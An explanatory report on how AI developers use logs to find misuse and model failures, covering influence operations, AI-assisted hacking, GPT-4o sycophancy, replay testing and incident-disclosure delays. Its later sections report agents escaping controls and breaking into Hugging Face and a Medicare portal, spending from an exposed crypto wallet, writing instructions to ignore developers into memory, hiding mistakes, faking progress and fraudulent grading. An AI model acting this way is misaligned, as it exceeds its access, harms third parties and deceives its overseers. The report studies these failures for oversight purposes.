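- The status report on Takaichi named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes attacking her.
- Another prompt described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details. The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence network in 2024.
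- A third prompt described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported on fake obituaries of him in 2023.

The hashtag is the strongest evidence, because such a rare phrase is unlikely to appear in both places by coincidence. The material investigators found did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. Without the user's paperwork, OpenAI would have had nothing in its logs to connect these posts.

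The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. By late November, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. These counts were probably incomplete, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But the wider effort also did poorly by the user's own figures. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

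However, views are a poor measure of harassment, because a threat only has to reach one person. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped entirely. The X account of one critic, Hui Bo, was restricted, as the user had described, but OpenAI could not determine whether the operators' false complaints had caused the restriction. OpenAI could not prove or disprove many of the user's claims, because the evidence was offline or available only to the social media companies.

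### The Russian and Iranian "false fronts"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists.

The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the operators discussed pay, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably controlled it. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and its local employees apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also had ChatGPT draft fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

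OpenAI had to look at news coverage to find out what had happened to these fakes. The operators claimed, for example, that they had posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories had appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some including a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The Bolivian government had denied a fake recording in which a water company employee warned of an imminent state of emergency.

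Press coverage showed that the hoaxes had spread, and the chats showed who claimed to be behind them. Some of the campaigns had not previously been attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their reports at face value, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

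OpenAI did not name the group responsible but suspected a link to Politology, a Russian organization that reportedly took over Wagner's influence work. One reason was that the operators asked about Politology far more than about any other Russian organization. A month earlier, Anthropic had linked the propagandist in the Central African Republic to Politology.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write pitches to editors in the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles at about a dozen outlets. Some of the evidence about who wrote them came from other companies. Instagram's public account information placed one of the journalists, supposedly an American freelancer, in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI thought a commercial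 firm might be running the campaign for a client but could not identify the firm.

OpenAI and Anthropic judge reach with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI. The scale runs from 1 to 6, where 1 means the content stayed within one community on one platform. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5, the first it had given, and the Iranian articles a 4. It gave the Iranian operators' social media comments a 2 because hardly anyone responded to them.

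The scale measures how far a story travels rather than how many people believe it. Fact-checks and official denials counted as evidence of the Russian campaign's reach, even though they may have convinced most readers that the stories were false. The Iranian rating also needs caution, because one outlet's nearly two million Facebook followers do not show how many people read the articles. Another outlet was the community section of Daily Kos, whose staff do not review posts before publication, so an article's appearance there does not show that an editor found it credible.

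### Anthropic's and Google's reports

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The August report describes several fraud cases, including a romance scam bot and an online store for stolen payment cards.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) covers a single spying campaign, which the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The certification company AI CERTs reports that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but adds that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic used the more cautious phrase "suspected state-sponsored" when it returned to the campaign in September 2026.

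Anthropic has also published a study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The share could be lower among all hackers who use Claude, including those who weren't banned, because a request for malware is probably easier to recognize than an innocent-looking question about a company's staff.

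The September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, from surveillance to biological misuse. Its cases include nine influence operations and a Russian group that spied on more than 20 organizations. Most of the influence content attracted little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media, which already had an audience.

Google publishes similar findings about Gemini through its Threat Intelligence Group. The group also investigates break-ins at other organizations, so it can study malware from victims' computers as well as chats. OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigators usually start with the chats and have to look elsewhere for evidence of the effects.

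### Whether abusers gain speed or new abilities

These reports often conclude that AI lets abusers do familiar things faster. OpenAI said that the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, similarly finds that hackers used models to gather information, debug malware and write phishing messages, but rarely for novel attacks.

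The evidence is fairly good for influence operations, because anyone can see the posts and their view counts. In one Russian campaign described in OpenAI's February 2026 report, some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-generated batch received almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the text. This supports Nimmo's point from 2024 that distribution is the main difficulty.

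Recent hacking cases fit the claim less well. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 organizations, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people just a year earlier. CyberScoop summarizes the September report as evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. In July, researchers documented the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself.

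Anthropic nevertheless concluded that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. Some attackers exploited previously unknown software flaws, but they did so in familiar ways. AI can still give a person an ability they lacked, even if others already had it. One operator in China who spoke no Arabic used Claude to hold recruitment conversations in Syrian dialect. Spies have recruited people in foreign languages for centuries, but this one would previously have needed an interpreter.

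How much of an attacker's success is due to AI is harder to determine, because nobody can observe the same attacker working without it. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese hacking group as undergraduates, but one had already interned at a security company, so their case may not show that AI lets beginners run advanced operations.

The people who get caught are also a biased sample, because careless people are easier to find. A worker at the Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer", and Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude where they worked. The developer's logs also don't cover people who use another company's model or a downloaded one with its safeguards removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines the use of such altered models.

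The companies then choose which cases to publish, which can push the bias in the opposite direction. Suppose that 20 out of 100 abusers are highly skilled, and that a company catches 10% of the skilled ones and 60% of the others. It catches two skilled abusers and 48 others, so 4% of those it catches are skilled, compared with 20% of all abusers. If it then publishes the five most interesting cases, including both skilled ones, the published share is 40%. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are notable rather than typical, so readers can learn from them what kinds of misuse are possible but not how common each kind is.

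### What the reports leave out

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month. This rate does not measure how much abuse there is. If it doubled next year, the cause might be more propaganda, better detection or more investigators.

The reports also give no detection rates, which are difficult to calculate because a company cannot count the abusers it misses. One rough method, which ecologists use to count animals, requires two independent ways of finding cases. If internal systems find $n_1$ operations, outside tips identify $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both groups, the estimated total is

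$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If the company detected 40 operations internally and received tips about 10, with four appearing in both groups, the estimated total would be 100 operations, of which it had found 46. The true total would probably be higher, because both methods are likely to catch careless operators and miss careful ones. A company could also hire testers to run harmless imitation campaigns, then publish the share it caught.

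Some cases give a rough idea of how long detection takes. Attackers used one stolen customer key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month. Anthropic says it disrupted the network of 70 fake news sites "early", before the network had built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles.

The case studies also leave out wrongful bans. A company that bans accounts for coordinated behaviour may sometimes ban colleagues who share a template, and counting successful appeals would miss wrongly banned users who gave up. Without an error rate, readers cannot tell whether a rise in bans reflects better detection or looser standards for banning.

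Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. Microsoft published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributed to Russian spies, and the FBI warned the public about a scam whose perpetrators used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers. Such evidence shows that the attacks or scams happened, but only someone with access to the chats can check how much the model contributed or whether the company has described the conversations fairly.

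The companies have reasons for withholding detail. Anthropic says that determined abusers continuously test its safeguards, and describing exactly what gave them away would help them avoid detection next time. The chats may also contain victims' names and payments, which OpenAI redacts from the excerpts it publishes. OpenAI had not answered a question about exactly how it disrupts abusers when Dark Reading published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* in 2024.

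These reasons justify keeping detection methods and private messages secret, but they are less convincing reasons to withhold totals and error rates. A scammer would learn little from the share of bans that a company later reversed. An independent auditor could review a random sample of bans in confidence and publish only how many were justified.

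## How use exposes model failures, and how long it takes

Logs also record failures caused by the model rather than the user. Developers have found some of these within days and others only after months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

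Before releasing a new version, OpenAI runs fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to the model, and runs safety tests, which at the time dealt mostly with malicious users. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of people and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. For this update, the fixed tests looked good and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the other results. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no release test for it and had not made it an explicit part of the hands-on testing.

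Those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, which are the scores that training pushes a model to raise. The A/B test then measured success partly by the same ratings. If users rate flattery highly, training produces more of it and the test results improve. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem that a model can learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings, changes to memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial on their own, but together had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

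OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came three days after the rollout began, and the previous version was fully restored after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short episode reached many people.

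Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Data from real use helped cause this failure and then exposed it. The fault came to light quickly, partly because it was easy to spot. It began on a known date and showed up in ordinary conversations. Most faults are rarer, and many have no clear starting date.

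### Signs of psychosis, suicidal intent and dependence

In its review of the episode, OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The company had researched emotional reliance but had not included it in its release tests. Six months later, in October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies would become standard for new models. It also gave the company's first estimates of how common such conversations were. The last column below uses the figure of 800 million weekly users that TechBriefly (2025) reported at the time.

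| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person may show several signs. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

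OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement could significantly change these numbers, and says it accepts some false positives to miss fewer people. A classifier that wrongly flagged just one message in 10,000 would produce the whole 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania. The estimates also cannot show whether ChatGPT makes anyone ill. In any group of 800 million people, some will be in crisis in a given week, and OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

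The figures were still useful for deciding what to fix. OpenAI trained the model to respond better, with help from more than 170 clinicians who wrote ideal replies, analysed responses or rated their safety. It estimates that, in real use, replies that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about mental health or suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance, than with the GPT-5 version of 15 August. It published the reductions but not the rates, so outsiders can't work out how many people in crisis still get a poor reply.

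OpenAI also ran tests made up of difficult conversations:

| Subject | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards, old GPT-5 | New GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automatic scores indicated. These results do not contradict each other, because the two comparisons have different starting points. But the clinicians' judgment is more independent, because OpenAI had trained the model towards the same definition of a good reply that its automatic graders applied. The clinicians still agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI deliberately built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around difficult cases in which its existing models were not yet giving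 ideal responses, so the tests can show progress on known failures but not how often failures occur.

### Faults that users do not report

A person whose harmless chat triggers a safety filter may never find out, so a filter can make the same mistake for a long time without anyone complaining. In 2024, Anthropic used Clio to look for these false alarms. It clustered the conversations its classifiers had flagged and looked for clusters that a second model rated as harmless. Besides the CVs and Dungeons & Dragons statistics, these included ordinary programming questions about security or networking, and conversations about choosing a profile picture.

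Anthropic found that its classifiers had missed conversations in clusters with high concern scores and few flags. The classifiers did poorly on translations, role-play and requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence. They flagged only 60% of the conversations in the novel cluster. Claude may still have refused a request that the classifiers did not flag.

Clusters of errors are more useful here than single errors, which might be due to chance. A cluster of missed translations, for instance, shows engineers what kind of example to add to the classifier's training data.

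OpenAI has tried to find faults in ChatGPT by looking for conversations in which the user becomes more upset. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to find these conversations and assess whether ChatGPT caused this. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

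In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether whole rows should go. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows and made no backup. The fault became apparent only because the user came back to say that the data was gone. If the user had given up and closed the window, the log would have looked like a success. In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to finish some work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

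More capable judges did better in Sheahan's tests, with GPT-5 ahead of the older models o3 and o1. A developer that still has its old logs could therefore find new faults by searching them again with a newer model. But a search for worsening moods would probably have missed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery become happier as the conversation goes on.

### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

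The GPT-4o update passed tests that people had written in advance. OpenAI has since developed a way to test new models on what users actually ask, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced in June. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for the monthly payment on a loan. The procedure is:

1. OpenAI removes identifying details, keeps the conversation up to the question, and deletes the old model's answer.
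2. The unreleased model writes a new answer, which the user never sees.
3. Other models search a large number of such answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Graders count how often each known kind occurs, and OpenAI uses the result as its forecast for the new model.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast.

Real conversations are also useful as test material because models can often recognize an artificial test and may behave better during it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 guess whether a conversation came from a test. It classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, almost the same share of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of each traditional set of test tasks.

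The study covered 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between versions, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of prohibited content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

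For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Many rates had hardly changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that without them their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

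Calculator hacking is also the method's main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a replay would have exposed it before release. But it is only one fairly common fault, found in hindsight, so we can infer little from it about how many rarer faults the search would miss.

Agents are harder to test this way because they work with files and websites that keep changing, and an unreleased model could do real damage on live systems. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections, a model classifying sessions as real or simulated did no better than chance.

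The replays leave out business accounts, API traffic, Codex and people who do not let OpenAI train on their chats. They also leave out any conversation with a file attached, such as the CV that the woman in Ohio uploaded. Independent auditors and other outsiders can run a weaker version on WildChat, without access to anyone's private messages. According to OpenAI, predictions from it were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates.

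### How rare a fault can be before a sample misses it

If a fault occurs in a share $r$ of conversations, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is $(1-r)^n$. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, an analyst needs

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

Detecting a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 therefore requires a sample of about 300,000. The table applies the rule to sample sizes used in this field. The last column shows how often a fault at the limit would occur in 2.5 billion messages, roughly ChatGPT's daily volume in mid-2025.

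| Sample size | Example | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing once | Occurrences a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | One month in the first release of Signals | 1 in 33,000 | 75,000 |
| 250,000 | Each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot | 1 in 83,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.3 million | OpenAI's replay study, all versions | 1 in 430,000 | 5,800 |
| 14.65 million | Google's ATLAS | 1 in 4.9 million | 510 |

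These limits assume that the analyst recognizes the fault when it appears. If a grader catches only one case in five, the sample has to be five times as large. Searching where faults are more common helps, but Sheahan's unhappy conversations were only about twice as likely to contain one, so searching only those would roughly halve the number an analyst had to read.

A fault also has to be much more common to be reported than to be seen once. Suppose a company samples 250,000 messages and reports only groups of at least 50. A fault rarer than 1 in 5,000 messages will then usually go unreported, even though it could affect nearly 500,000 messages a day on a service that handles 2.5 billion. At exactly 1 in 5,000, the count would still fall below 50 about half the time. The fault would have to occur in about 1 in 4,000 messages to have a 95% chance of reaching the threshold, and all the cases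 would have to be grouped in the same cluster.

OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The company could run a classifier over every message instead of a sample, but it would then have to find the real cases among the false alarms.

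### Agents that acted without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their controls, gained internet access and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases in which its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had acted without authorization. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

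The best-documented of these began on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released in November:

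- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
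- On 19 September, three months after the breach, the prime minister's office learned of it.

OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained about how long OpenAI had taken to reveal it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

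Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. A third found publicly exposed details of someone's cryptocurrency wallet and, on 26 June, spent money from it to complete a test. In both cases the agent's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical, followed by a decision to go ahead. OpenAI could have searched for those doubts at the time, but it didn't discover the payment until September.

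The model that graded the hospital task did not consistently flag the break-in. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argues that earlier training had probably rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that doesn't detect cheating still rewards the result. GPT-4o's ratings had a similar flaw, since they rewarded replies that pleased people whether or not the replies were good for them.

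*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more cases, which OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In one, a model used summaries as its memory and wrote instructions in them to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In others, models hid mistakes, searched GitHub for leaked passwords to online services, or uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six to the previous October, but Forlini gives January as the earliest date on the whole page.

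Privacy does not explain most of these delays. Many of the incidents happened in OpenAI's training and testing runs, which its staff could read without reading customers' messages. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls to catch the incidents and that its models had improved faster than expected. OpenAI also had no routine for disclosing them. It had treated such behaviour "largely as a research question" to report in publications, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

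That history makes it hard to know how complete the public list is. When OpenAI agents targeted a German wiki, the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect many organizations, so the number of notifications does not prove that the list is missing cases.

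OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs and cut off live internet access during them. In the newest case on the page, a grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports. That case dates from 6 October and was public within ten days.

### Delays compared with releases and legal deadlines

The delays below run from the start of an incident or the end of a study period to the first remedy, warning or publication. The publication date for Signals comes from OpenAI, and the date for ATLAS comes from Iscenko and colleagues.

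| Case | Start of incident or end of data | Action or publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April: OpenAI changes the system prompt | 3 days |
| Fraudulent grading reports | 6 October 2026 | By 16 October: public page | At most 10 days |
| OpenAI Signals | 30 September 2026 | 26 October: update | 26 days |
| Anthropic Economic Index, March edition | February 2026 | March 2026: report | 40 days |
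| Medicare breach | 19 June 2026 | 10 September: email to the agency | 83 days |
| Google's ATLAS | 19 April 2026 | 23 July: report | 95 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June 2026 | Mid-October: public page | About 110 days |
| Earliest upload to a public website | October 2025 | 16 September 2026: public disclosure | About 11 months |

Delays matter less for studies than for incidents, because a company's own staff can use a study's results before publishing them. Outsiders have to wait, and by then the model may have changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and released the four versions of GPT-5 in the replay study over about seven months. In both periods, new versions came a little over two months apart on average. The Medicare warning and ATLAS both took longer than that. The agent that spent the cryptocurrency belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and by the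 time the public learned of the payment, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6 Astra.

Laws in California and the European Union now set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. OpenAI's rules, which it announced with the six cases in September, also cover less serious incidents.

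| Rules | Kind of incident | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
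| OpenAI | Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| OpenAI | Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| OpenAI | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed limit |

The legal deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to email the agency. A 15-day deadline could have cut the delay after discovery by about half. A company that rarely searches its logs also finds fewer incidents to report, so a deadline of this kind works well only alongside a duty to monitor.

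The Medicare breach might not have triggered either law anyway. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Entering a statistics portal probably meets neither test. The EU code is broader, but it is unclear how it applies to an unreleased model that breaks into a server in Australia. Under both, developers report to regulators, but the organization that most needed the warning was Services Australia. Under OpenAI's own rules, a case involving a third party would probably go on the track with no fixed time limit.

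### Whether learning from use works

The argument for iterative deployment holds only if use leaves evidence of a problem and the developer notices it, understands the cause and acts in time.

Many failures leave evidence, especially when users complain, as they did about the deleted spreadsheet. But when someone follows bad advice and doesn't return, there is no trace of the failure. ATLAS is large, but it has no information about whether a conversation achieved what the user wanted.

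Whether a developer notices a fault depends on how common it is and how hard the developer looks. Samples can reliably reveal faults that affect one conversation in a thousand. Much rarer faults require a targeted search, and the agent incidents show that even a break-in can go unnoticed in the logs for weeks if nobody has set up such a search.

Once a developer has noticed a fault, it can often find the cause by rerunning the same conversation with a different model or setting. Williams and colleagues traced their largest forecasting errors to the simulation this way. Causes that lie in training are harder to find. Four days after it began withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still had only an early assessment of which changes had combined to cause the problem.

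Acting is usually the quickest step when the developer runs the model itself, since it can restore an old version for everyone in about a day. The harm in the meantime depends on the whole delay. If a fault occurs at rate $r$ among $V$ messages a day and the developer takes $T$ days to fix it, the number of failures before the fix is

$$r \times V \times T.$$

At 2.5 billion messages a day, a fault in one message per million would occur 12,500 times in five days and 207,500 times in 83 days. If the fault is a rude or flattering reply, a developer may reasonably accept that many failures in order to find the problem. Accepting them is much harder to justify when a single failure could kill someone, because restoring the old model does not undo the harm.

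The argument is weakest for harms from uses that people have not yet tried. If a million conversations contain no example of some failure, the 3/*r* rule gives 95% confidence that its rate is below three in a million, but only among conversations like those in the sample. When a model gains a new ability, people start asking for different things, and the old sample provides almost no evidence about those requests. Replays have the same weakness because they reuse questions people asked an earlier model. The first time someone uses a model to cause a disaster, the logs may contain no evidence of the danger before the conversation that made it possible. Williams and colleagues warn that their results should not reassure anyone about sudden jumps in what models can do.

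The best answer to this objection is to release a model to a small group first, which has worked at least once. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi.

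A small group mainly finds common faults, though. If staff give a model 10,000 tasks, they could easily miss a failure that occurs less than three times in 10,000. They may also not try the harmful things a criminal would. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend combining replays with tests aimed at rare and severe risks, since those tests don't depend on a user attempting the harm.

Limiting the number of users also protects only against harms that begin with users. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI, and staff had asked it only to research medical spending.

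## What developers cannot see of API and business use

Most findings so far come from conversations people typed into a developer's own app. Many businesses instead connect their own software to a model through an API, and the developer receives only what that software sends.

### A coding job that arrives as 40 requests

Suppose a programmer at a shipping company asks a coding agent why some invoices are a cent too high. The agent runs on the company's computers and sends the question to Claude through the API. Claude replies with an instruction to open a file. The agent opens it and sends the contents in a second request. Claude then replies with an instruction to open another file or with a proposed change, and the exchange continues until the tests pass.

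In a typical Claude Code session, the user writes about four prompts and Claude takes around ten actions after each, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If the shipping company's agent takes as many actions and each needs one request, Anthropic receives the job as about 40 requests.

The API normally has no memory of earlier requests, so an agent resends the conversation each time. If the agent takes 40 steps to fix a problem, request 23 may contain the original question and the first 22 steps but not the last 17, so a classifier can't tell from that request whether the fix worked. A request contains even less context if the agent hands part of the job to a helper agent. Anthropic might then receive only a page of tax rates and a question about rounding, which could also have come from an accountant or a student.

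All 40 requests arrive under the company's account, so the AI developer cannot tell whether one programmer or several sent them. Only the company finds out whether the next invoices are right.

Sampling makes the job even harder to reconstruct. If Anthropic analyzed a random one in 1,000 requests, it would have about a 4% chance of picking at least one request from this job and less than a 0.1% chance of picking two. Counting requests also overstates the share of jobs that take many requests. Ten coding jobs of this length would produce as many records as 400 emails drafted in one request each, so coding would make up half the records but about 2% of the jobs.

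Misuse can be spread across requests in the same way. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes how a hacker can also ask a series of questions that each look like ordinary research and reveal an attack only when read together.

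### What OpenAI and Anthropic may keep

By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains its models on API data. Both normally keep the text for about a month to look for abuse, and both offer zero data retention to customers they approve. The OpenAI terms below come from its API documentation, and the Anthropic terms mainly from Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
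|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | 30 days |
| Who can get zero retention | Approved customers who accept additional requirements | Approved customers, one organization at a time |
| Models not covered | OpenAI can exclude models for a particular customer after written notice | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, unless the customer has special permission or stores the text itself |
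| Data the company may still keep | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Flagged text, for up to 2 years; results of safety classifiers |

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the company keeps conversations by default. One passage says it does so only with its most powerful models, but the settings page labels 30 days of retention "standard". When Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention requirement for those models in June, it told customers without zero retention that nothing would change, which suggests that 30 days was already normal.

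Zero retention also depends on which features a customer uses. If a bank with a zero-retention agreement uploads a document to Anthropic's file store, the document stays there until someone deletes it or it expires. If the bank submits a batch of requests for later processing, Anthropic keeps them for 29 days. The agreement doesn't cover either service, or the ordinary chat interface on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans.

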